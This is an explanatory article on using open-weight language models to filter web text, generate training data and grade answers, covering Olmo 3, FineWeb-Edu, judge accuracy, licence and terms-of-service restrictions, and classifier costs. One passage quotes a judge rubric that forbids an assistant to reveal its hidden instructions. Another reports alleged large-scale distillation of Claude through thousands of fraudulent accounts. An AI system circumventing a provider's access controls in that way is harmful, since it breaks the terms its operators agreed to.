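# Using open language models to filter, grade and generate training data, and how far their grades can be trusted

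## The three jobs a model does in a data pipeline

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this by training on trillions of tokens, which someone has to choose. Turning the raw predictor into an assistant also requires example answers and judgments about which answers are good. Developers used to choose most of the text with hand-written rules and have people do most of the writing and grading. They now give much of this work to other language models, in three roles. A filter decides which text stays in the training set. A generator writes new training text. A judge grades an answer or picks the better of two. The model that trains on the result is called the student model. For example, if a smaller model trains on answers written by DeepSeek's R1, the smaller model is the student.

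Some of these models are closed, which means a company runs the model on its own machines and customers send it text. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them under the accompanying licence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, since OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights under a permissive licence but did not publish the details of the training.

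Generation came first. Closed OpenAI models produced two early and much-copied instruction sets, Self-Instruct (2022) and Stanford's Alpaca (2023), by expanding 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000. Judging became standard practice after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The turning point for filtering web text was FineWeb-Edu (2024), a set of pages picked by a small classifier trained to imitate a large model's scores for educational value. *propella-1* (2026) calls this the dominant method since then. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), model-based filtering also mattered more than any other choice in DCLM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering the web, and a 7-billion-parameter model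 there reached 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 40% less computing than the previous best.

### A web page becomes training data

Training has two phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of requests, answers and preferences, such as a few million questions with model answers. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models as well as the weights, so an outsider can follow a document through both phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

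A page on a teacher's website that explains how to factor a quadratic, for example, enters the pipeline through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Software strips out the HTML and keeps the text. Rules that need little compute then remove pages from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long texts, pages full of symbols or stock spam phrases, and anything that is not in English. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion. If other sites have copied the lesson under their own headers, only the most recently crawled copy is kept.

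The filter is the first step that measures the quality of the text. The Olmo team trained a small, fast classifier to tell chat conversations, instruction data and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, and used it to score every page. They ranked the pages within each of 24 topics and divided each ranking into twenty tiers. A page's tier determines how often it appears in the training data. On one of the example curves, the team drops the bottom 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% so that it appears seven times.

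A filter can also be a full language model with a prompt. To filter academic PDFs, the same team showed the first page of each document to Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and asked whether it contained sensitive personal information. A smaller Gemma then identified the type of document, which matters because a name next to an employer is harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. Rules that combined the two answers removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using a fine-tuned version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to filter individual lines and remove the adverts and navigation bars left in otherwise good pages.

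A generator may also rewrite the teacher's page. For a late stage of base training, the Olmo team had Qwen3 rewrite a high-scoring collection of maths pages, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. The student model can therefore be trained on the same lesson twice, once in the teacher's words and once in Qwen3's.

### A user's question becomes a lesson

This phase produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and so may follow a question with five more questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to make it do what a written request asks. For example, the Olmo team gave Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, Wikipedia passages and a list of constraints, and had it write reading-comprehension questions. Nearly every model used as a prompted filter, generator or judge is instruction-tuned.

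Suppose someone asked a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the exchange ended up in WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. To create training data for the version of Olmo that reasons at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 writes a chain of reasoning and an answer to the question. The Olmo team then filters the collected examples, partly by topic, and removes or reduces the number of some kinds, such as requests for pictures, which Olmo cannot draw. The bread question passes, and Olmo is trained to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer.

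The bread question can be reused in a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs for their reasoning model without a judge. For every prompt, they marked the answer from Qwen3 32B as better and the answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as worse. For the version that answers directly, they added pairs in which GPT-4.1, a closed model, graded several candidates, and they used the worst as the rejected answer.

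The last step is reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers, each gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No program can check an explanation of stale bread, so Qwen3 32B judges each answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the user had asked for the roots of a quadratic, a verifier would have been enough. A verifier is a program that compares the student's answer with the known one or, for code, runs a set of tests.

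Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example condensed from a real case. Under one criterion, a coding assistant must not repeat its hidden instructions to the user. The user asks it to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The model judge passes this answer because the key stayed secret, but it should have failed it because the assistant recited a rule from its hidden instructions.

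The roles also overlap. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a generator turns pretraining documents into question-and-answer pairs, and a judge with 3.8 billion parameters grades each pair from 1 to 5. The pipeline keeps only pairs graded 4 or 5, so the judge also serves as the filter.

### Why builders reach for open weights

The most obvious reason to use an open model is cost. Idahl and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to label documents on 18 properties. It labels 27 documents a second on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about 10 processor-hours per million documents. Labelling Olmo's 9.7 billion web documents would therefore take some 100,000 processor-hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their accounts, that is around $200,000, a lot for labelling but under a tenth of the $2.75 million they give as the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model. Longer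 documents would cost more. Owning the weights also means that speed depends only on hardware. Idahl and colleagues once used 3,936 older processors to label roughly 500 million documents in three and a half hours.

Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider's rate limits and schedule. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, planned to grade conversations about mental health with a preview version of Google's Gemini Flash, but Google capped it at about 8.5 requests a minute, and they had to switch to another version before they could start. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model or change it silently, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns, and then nobody can rerun the original grading. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses only open-weight models because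 downloaded weights don't change.

A builder who has a model's weights can compute the probability of every possible output, a use that *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) mentions alongside inspecting the model's internal states. In grading, the builder can use these probabilities to average the possible grades. A judge that prints "4" may have put 55% of its probability on 4, 40% on 5 and 5% on 3. The average, 4.35, distinguishes that answer from one where the 4 was nearly certain.

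Privacy matters most with material like that of Keeman and Keeman, whose judge runs locally so that no transcript is sent to an outside service. Licences are another reason to use open models, though a less clear one, because some open-weight models also carry restrictions. The Olmo team had Qwen3 rewrite those maths pages because an existing rewritten set came from Meta's open-weight Llama models and carried Llama's restrictions.

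These advantages have to be weighed against the price of the hardware, the skill it takes to run it, and the quality of the grades. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 rubric checks with human-made labels. Some checks concerned research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others concerned full coding-agent logs of about 49,000 tokens. Each model's score is the average of the share of met criteria it passed and the share of unmet criteria it rejected, so guessing scores 50.

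| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K2.6) | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Small open-weight model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators, before settling disagreements | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Kimi K2.6 is close behind on reports, where it beat Claude Opus 4.7, and further behind on the long logs. The small model is worrying because a builder who picked it for its price after testing it on reports would get a judge that does badly on coding logs. *OSReward* (2026), which compares judges of agents that operate computers, shows the same pattern. The leading open-weight judges closely trail the closed ones, and smaller open models account for most of the average gap. A 9-billion-parameter judge trained for the task reached the closed models' average, so a small model can work if the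 builder is willing to train it.

Paying for a closed model does not guarantee reliable grades either. Off-the-shelf open-weight judges did worse than closed ones in Keeman and Keeman's mental-health test, but the closed ones disagreed badly among themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of replies to users in crisis as failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the same replies as failures. Strong closed judges also tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six of them provided about as much information as 1.9 independent judges on one standard test of preference pairs. Adding five open-weight judges raised the figure to 3.8, even though they were individually less accurate on that test. For hard items, it may make sense to use both open and closed judges.

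### What the number means

The teacher's page scored well because it resembles the chats and explanations that the classifier learned from. The better answer about bread got its label because a bigger model wrote it. If the judge returned 0.8 for the student's own attempt, that is the score Qwen3 32B produces when it reads that answer under that prompt. These are facts about models, but the builder wants to know whether a person who understands the subject would agree and whether training on the item will improve the student.

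*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-quality example as one that moves the model being trained from its current state towards a stated goal. Quality then depends on the model and the goal as well as the text, so a fixed scorer can only approximate it. In the Olmo project, the same answers lowered or raised a model's scores depending on how they were used, though a judge that saw only the answers would have graded them the same both times. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of their student model to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used those answers as the preferred ones in preference pairs, the average rose to 72.9.

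So when a model gives an item 4 out of 5, what is the 4 evidence of?

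## Checking what the licence allows

Before deciding how far to trust a model's grades, a builder needs to know whether they may train on the data. Three documents can restrict a piece of generated data. The licence on the weights binds whoever downloads and runs the model. The terms of a hosted service bind whoever sends text to its models. The licence on a published dataset covers people who download the text later, and a publisher can only pass on rights they already have. Stanford, for example, released Alpaca for non-commercial use only and gave OpenAI's ban on building competing models as one of its reasons. A more permissive licence on Alpaca would not have changed what Stanford had agreed with OpenAI.

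### One model under two sets of terms

Google published the weights of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google promises developers that they can build on the model without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Someone who downloads the weights can have Gemma 4 write a million exam questions and train any model on them.

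Google also runs the model for customers. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced a hosted version on the same day, and developers can also use Gemma models through the Gemini API, Google's paid and free service for programmers. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services". The ban applies to the service, whichever model answers, and a reply in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question* applies the API's rules to Gemma. The reply also warns that Google may use prompts and responses from the free tier to improve its products, which matters to anyone labelling private documents. The same million questions may therefore come with or without a restriction, depending on whose computer produced them.

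Other hosts add their own terms. Databricks, a data-processing company that resells access to Google's models, bars customers from using the output to develop a similar or competing product. NVIDIA lists four sets of terms for one Gemma variant: its trial service terms, its own model licence, Apache 2.0 and Google's older Gemma terms. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose output to third parties, which would rule out publishing a dataset, but Google exempts some models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. A builder should therefore record both the model and where it ran.

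### What the licences on weights cover

Licences on model weights treat generated data in roughly four ways, and Meta has used three of them. The strictest is in the 2023 Llama 2 licence, which bars licensees from using the model "or any output or results" to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and its derivatives.

On a plain reading, the clause covers scoring and filtering as much as generated text, because a grade is surely a result, and a filter that picks better documents improves the model trained on them. The clause is limited to improving large language models, so it doesn't seem to cover a small classifier trained on Llama 2's scores, at least until someone uses the classifier to choose pretraining data. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* summarises the restriction differently, as a ban on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". This is wider than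 the licence because it includes other kinds of model, but narrower because it mentions only training. The difference matters in practice because Llama 3 came with the same ban, and the FineWeb-Edu team trained their much-copied web filter on scores from Llama 3 70B Instruct.

Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows the change from one version to the next. Licensees may now train other models on the output, on conditions. The full text of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) sets out two that matter here:

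- Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model", and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name.
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release of Llama 3.2 must ask Meta for a separate licence.

The naming rule also covers Llama models used as filters or judges, because its wording includes "otherwise improve". It applies to any AI model, so a published quality classifier that learned from Llama 3.2's scores would need "Llama" in its name. It doesn't apply to a model that never leaves the company. Meta gives the example of a developer who writes a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1 405B, pretrains a new model on it and has to release that model as "Llama Xxxx". The user-count condition affects only a few very large firms, and because it is based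 on a single month, it doesn't affect a start-up that grows later.

Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* repeat the naming rule. People outside Meta sometimes try to enforce it. In *Consider renaming the model*, a commenter on the model-sharing site Hugging Face pasted the clause under somebody's published model. Meta also does not grant companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. A firm based in Berlin therefore can't use Llama 4 as its judge, even if it follows the naming rule.

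Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4, define a "Model Derivative" to include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition explicitly mentions training on synthetic data. The output is not a derivative, and Google claims no rights in it. A dataset of Gemma 3 text can therefore circulate without the terms, but a student model trained on it to imitate Gemma 3 comes under them. Anyone who distributes the student must pass on Google's list of prohibited uses and a copy of the terms, and must delete the student too if Google terminates the agreement over a breach. Llama 3.2's licence requires deleting only Meta's own materials after termination.

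Scoring mostly falls outside this definition because of its wording about purpose. When the Olmo team used Gemma 3 to identify PDFs containing personal information, they weren't trying to make Olmo behave like Gemma. A small classifier trained to reproduce Gemma's scores is a closer call, since it is meant to perform similarly to Gemma on that one task. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* applies the same definition to the company's medical models.

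Permissive licences are much simpler. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the two common ones, require anyone who copies the licensed software to keep the licence text and notices, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither restricts how the output is used. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT and expressly stated that users may train other models on it. Meta has also moved to a permissive licence for an open model it released in August, whose page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

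Models in the same family can have different licence terms. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 32B, which wrote reading questions for Olmo, under Apache 2.0, but released the 72-billion-parameter model of the same generation under its own licence, which requires developers to credit Qwen when they distribute a model trained on its output. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared three months apart with opposite rules on training. The licence file to read, and to keep a copy of, is the one that came with the exact version.

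### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

For closed models, the builder can check only the terms of service. The three largest American providers all ban using their services to build competitors, but differences in wording affect how the ban applies to grades.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. Output means whatever the service returns, including a grade from 1 to 5, but the agreement doesn't define "compete". It has an exception for models whose main purpose is to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. A team can therefore have a GPT model score 500,000 web pages, train a classifier on the scores and use it in-house. The exception does not settle whether the team can then use that classifier to select pretraining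 data for a rival chatbot. OpenAI could argue that its output helped to develop the chatbot, and the customer could reply that OpenAI allowed the classifier knowing that classifiers are used to sort data.

Those details need checking against the current text, because ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version of the agreement in force since 1 January 2026. In July 2026, its record of OpenAI's consumer terms for Europe still included the ban on competing models.

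Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The clause doesn't distinguish between kinds of output, so grading a rival chatbot's answers with Claude looks as risky as having Claude write them. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* only partly clarifies the rule. It allows classifiers, content categorisation systems and summarisation tools that don't compete with Anthropic, but it prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how a classifier learns from Claude's labels. The page also opens with a ban on training any AI model without written permission. The sensible reading is that the rules allow narrow tools but not general chatbots, though a company with money at stake would be safer getting that confirmed in writing.

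Google's API clause on developing models that compete with its services is about as broad as Anthropic's. Using Gemini to filter a general-purpose model's training data counts as using the service to develop that model, even if none of Gemini's text ends up in the data.

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign ownership of the output to the customer, but owning a text doesn't release the customer from a promise not to use it in certain ways. Anthropic assigns ownership only if the customer keeps to the terms. The most likely penalty for breaking the promise is a suspended account. OpenAI's agreement also allows claims for lost profits, which it normally rules out, against customers who breach its list of restrictions.

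### Whether the terms bind someone who only downloads the data

Suppose a researcher pays OpenAI for 10,000 answers and posts them online, and someone else downloads the file and trains a chatbot on it. Can OpenAI take any action against the person who trained the chatbot?

A company like OpenAI has little basis in contract law for a claim against a stranger who trains on a posted file of its model's answers, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The stranger may not have an OpenAI account, and having one might not matter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines "Output" as text that the service produced from that customer's own input, and specifies that responses generated for other users don't count, so, read literally, a customer who trains on somebody else's GPT answers isn't using Output. The researcher who posted the file is more exposed to a claim, particularly under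 Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor.

A person accepts the Llama 3.2 licence by clicking a button or by using or distributing the "Llama Materials", which Meta defines as the model and its documentation. That definition doesn't include outputs, so someone who has only used a dataset of Llama's outputs has apparently not accepted the licence. But the naming rule covers "any outputs or results", without limiting them to the licensee's own. If someone has accepted the licence by running Llama 3.2 for an unrelated project, Meta could therefore apply the rule to Llama text they downloaded from someone else. Meta's FAQ goes further and describes the rule as applying to anyone who improves a model with Llama's output.

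The older Gemma terms may bind more people, because Google treats the use of a Model Derivative as acceptance. Under this wording, a developer who uses a downloaded dataset to train a model that imitates Gemma would become a party to the agreement by running that model. It is doubtful whether a court would hold them to terms they had never seen.

Copyright would solve the provider's problem, since it binds everyone without an agreement, but in the United States it protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, when it upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that a computer system had made on its own. An answer that a model writes to a short prompt therefore probably has no copyright for anyone to own or license. Parts of a dataset can still qualify, such as prompts people wrote or a selection people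 made with some creativity. Other countries may decide differently. The UK's 1988 copyright act, for instance, treats whoever made the arrangements for creating a computer-generated work as its author.

The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright does not cover a model's outputs or, for the most part, its weights, so there may be nothing to license. They also doubt that the terms can be enforced as contracts, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that try to recreate copyright where Congress gave none. When they wrote, they knew of accounts suspended over such terms, but of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction.

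Providers may also have a claim under trade-secret law. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal commentary, contrasts API access with buying a product. A product's owner may legally take it apart to learn how it works, but an API customer has only a conditional right to use the output. The commentary argues that if the customer breaks those conditions and hides it, the conduct starts to look like theft. This is a decent argument against an account holder who extracts a model's abilities through thousands of false accounts. It is much weaker against the stranger who downloads the resulting file, because publicly available answers are hardly secret. The argument would be stronger if the stranger knew that the file came from a concealed campaign.

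A closed provider's terms seriously constrain its customers but pose a fairly remote risk to people who only download a dataset, at least in the United States. Most large developers are customers and also download datasets, so they can't easily rely on this difference. They would have to show that a dataset came from outside the company and that none of their staff had helped to make it.

### A dataset with three models behind it

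Suppose a team has a closed OpenAI model write 50,000 prompts. A Llama 3.2 model answers them, and Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0, scores the answers from 1 to 5. The team keeps the answers that score 4 or 5 and publishes them under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the material if they credit the source.

| Part of the dataset | The team that made it | Someone who only downloads it |
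|---|---|---|
| Prompts from OpenAI's model | May not develop a competing model with them | Has no agreement with OpenAI about this text |
| Answers from Llama 3.2 | Must put "Llama" first in the name of any model they train on them and distribute | Probably free, unless they also use Llama 3.2; Meta describes the rule as covering anyone |
| Scores from Qwen3 32B | No condition | No condition |
| The collection, under CC BY 4.0 | Can license only the rights they hold | Must give credit where copyright applies |

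If the team wants to train its own general chatbot, the prompts are the main obstacle. Calling the chatbot "Llama" would meet Meta's naming rule but leave OpenAI's restriction on the prompts in place. If the team replaced the prompts with questions from real users and had Llama answer them, only the naming rule would remain. If Qwen3 answered them instead, that rule wouldn't apply either. The restrictions would be tighter if the answers had come from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.2, because Meta allowed Llama 3's output to be used to improve only Llama 3 and its derivatives.

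The problem is harder to see when the judge is a closed model. The published file might contain only prompts and answers, with the scores deleted and no text from the judge, but the team would still have used a closed model's output to develop a chatbot. Nobody could tell from the text, so the only protection is to record, for each row, every model that wrote, scored or filtered it, along with the version, the host, the date and the terms in force.

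### Distillation disputes and disclosure rules

Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually on the other's output. When Meta announced its return to open weights in August 2026, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasted the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

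In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade some answers against rubrics, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic, at least, regards grading as a form of distillation. The figures are the company's own, and it has a commercial interest in the matter, but its reading of its own terms matters to anyone who plans to use Claude as a judge.

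The European Union requires developers to disclose some of their use of other models. Under its AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open-weight one, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where developers must state whether they trained on data that AI models generated for them and name the general-purpose models on the market that produced it. A developer who trained a chatbot on a closed rival's answers would therefore have to name the rival's model publicly. The section covers generated data, so developers apparently don't have to mention a model that only scored or filtered existing documents.

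## Scoring web documents and training a cheap classifier on the scores

FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token collection of English web text that Hugging Face extracted from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and cleaned with rules. FineWeb-Edu is the subset that the educational classifier kept.

### How Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe taking 460,000 random pages from a 2024 snapshot and having Llama 3 70B Instruct score each from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama was the annotator model, the one whose scores the classifier learns to imitate. The prompt contains the page and five criteria, each worth one point:

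1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if adverts surround it.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education, but superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It suits teaching and introduces key ideas from school curricula, though it may be incomplete.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with clear writing and little irrelevant material.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school.

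Llama then writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. The team tried other formats and found that adding up points worked best. They specified school level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. This can also lower the scores of pages of intermediate difficulty. The teacher's page on factoring quadratics might get only 3 points, because the fourth requires ideas that aren't too advanced for grade school.

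The classifier uses an existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team left this model unchanged and added a linear regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained the regression on 410,000 of Llama's scores and kept 50,000 for testing. They round its decimal output to a whole number, so keeping pages that score 3 or above means keeping those with an output above roughly 2.5.

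At that cutoff, the classifier's F1 on the test pages was 82%. F1 combines precision (the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama had also scored 3 or more) and recall (the share of pages Llama scored 3 or more that the classifier kept). If both were 82%, Llama would have scored 18 of every 100 kept pages below 3, and the classifier would have missed 18 of every 100 pages that Llama scored 3 or more.

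The team trained small test models at several cutoffs and chose 3, which removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's longer online account, a cutoff of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, which they released as a separate dataset.

### Why the classifier has to be small

A rough calculation shows why nobody runs the large model over every document. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.85 billion documents and 4.13 trillion tokens in a copy of FineWeb with repeated web addresses removed, or about 700 tokens per document. At that average, FineWeb's full 15 trillion tokens would be about 21 billion documents. The scoring prompt adds perhaps 500 tokens, so the annotator would have to read about 1,200 tokens per document.

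Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model reads about 50,000 tokens a second on an H100. A 70-billion-parameter model does about 17.5 times as much work per token, so it would read about 2,900 tokens a second. The table uses the same $2 an hour as before.

| Job | Documents | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B scores everything | 21 billion | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Llama 3 70B scores the sample | 460,000 | 53 | about $100 |
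| FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores everything | 21 billion | 6,000 (reported) | $12,000 |
| Idahl and colleagues' 4B model labels everything | 21 billion | 216,000 | $430,000 |

The Llama estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. A 70-billion-parameter model usually needs several processors, which slows it down, but a server can speed it up by reusing its work on the part of the prompt that never changes. The gap between Llama and the classifier is about 400-fold, so neither effect matters much. Scoring everything with Llama would cost more than training the larger Olmo 3 model did.

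Labels cost so little that a builder who is unsure about the annotator can label the sample several times, with different models or prompts, and still spend most of the money on running the classifier.

### Which annotator, and for which languages

Hugging Face tried two Mixtral models and a jury that pooled their scores with Llama 3's. It reports that Llama 3 alone was the most reliable, but gives no figures. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) compared model annotators with people. Their method, JQL, starts with 511 English pages from FineWeb-Edu's labelled sample. Fifteen people scored the pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt as instructions, with three people scoring each page. At least two of the three gave the same score on 78.5% of pages. In a pilot without training, some raters had misunderstood the task despite the written instructions, so the team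 held a training session before the main study.

The team then machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages and had twelve open-weight models score them. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Annotator model | Correlation with people, average of 35 languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.684 |
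| Gemma 2 9B | 0.682 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.640 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.462 |

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it scores pages. Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 27B, and Qwen2.5 72B barely beat Qwen2.5 7B. The smallest model was clearly inadequate, and about half of its outputs weren't valid scores. All twelve models have newer successors, so the ranking is less useful now than the procedure, which a builder can repeat with a few hundred rated pages.

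Most models did about equally well across languages, with the prompt and their answers kept in English. The test pages were translations of the same 511 English pages, so the result shows that Gemma can read Finnish well enough to apply the criteria, but not how well it judges pages originally written in Finnish, such as forums, shops and local news.

Ali and colleagues built the classifier by putting a small neural network on top of a multilingual embedding model and training it on 500,000 documents spread across the 35 languages. It did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model had been trained on little text in those languages. It did about as well on Arabic, Thai and Chinese as on the European languages, although the classifier's training documents included none in those three.

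The annotators also use the scale differently. Gemma 3 27B ranked pages best but was among the worst at matching people's exact scores, because it gives higher scores overall. A cutoff of 3 therefore keeps much more text with Gemma's scores than with Llama's. To avoid this, Ali and colleagues set the cutoff as a percentile, such as the top 30% of documents by each classifier's scores. This makes annotators comparable and lets the builder decide how much text to keep. But it removes the same share of a bad crawl as of a good one, unless the builder computes the percentile over both together.

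### One score or many

An educational filter changes a dataset's mix of topics as well as its quality. Penedo and colleagues compared topics before and after filtering and found that the share of the dataset on education and teaching rose by 3.2 percentage points, while the share on business, finance and law fell by 3.2 and the share on film and entertainment fell by 2.8. Some of the removed pages were surely worthless, but a clear explanation of a tax rule may also score low because nobody would use it in a classroom.

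Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, read samples of FineWeb-Edu's scored documents and found that a fair number of low scorers had useful information but weren't written to teach. For German web text, they trained three classifiers instead of one. Of 496 million documents, 60.6% passed for coherence, 8.8% for information value and 6.1% for educational quality. Even if every educational document was also informative, filtering on the educational score alone would have discarded at least 13 million informative documents.

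Idahl and colleagues take this furthest. Their propella-1 models label 18 properties of a document, including reasoning depth, commercial bias, audience level and personal information. Someone building a dataset can then select documents with deep reasoning, little marketing and no personal details. The labels also show differences between sources. In German, the models rated writing and presentation as excellent in 21.4% of documents from a collection of PDFs, against 2.4% of web pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb.

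By the estimate above, the 4-billion-parameter model that provides this extra detail takes about 36 times as much compute to run as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The evidence for its labels is also limited, because the team tested them against Gemini 3 Pro's labels rather than people's, and hasn't yet tested whether selecting data by these properties improves a model trained on it.

A design that needs less compute gets several scores from one small classifier. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict nine quality scores and a topic in a single pass. A document must reach a minimum score on each of writing, coherence, completeness and safety, so excellent writing can't make up for an incomplete text. They add the scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, so a document can be valuable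 for one of these alone. They then choose documents by a weight that is 60% quality and 40% diversity, to avoid filling the dataset with similar pages.

CuraWeb is less concentrated by topic than FineWeb-Edu. In samples of 50 million documents, the three largest topics made up 26.5% of CuraWeb and 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu. Some of the nine scores overlap, although Li and colleagues describe them as largely independent. In their own figures, the writing score has a correlation of 0.69 with coherence and 0.66 with logic. Its correlation with educational value is only 0.17, so educational value adds information that the writing score doesn't capture. Before paying to score another property, a dataset builder can label a few thousand documents for it and check whether the existing scores already predict those labels.

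### One classifier or several combined

Two classifiers built to find high-quality text can pick very different documents. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's on the same crawl. DCLM's was trained on instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both picked only 10.1%, FineWeb-Edu's alone picked 35.4%, and DCLM's alone picked 54.4%.

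Su and colleagues wanted more text than either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier would keep, because they were preparing for training runs of 15 trillion tokens and repeating the same documents many times brings diminishing returns. They used Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B to rescore FineWeb-Edu's sample, trained a classifier on each set of scores, and added DCLM's classifier as a third. They left out FineWeb-Edu's own classifier because of the licence on the Llama 3 scores it was trained on.

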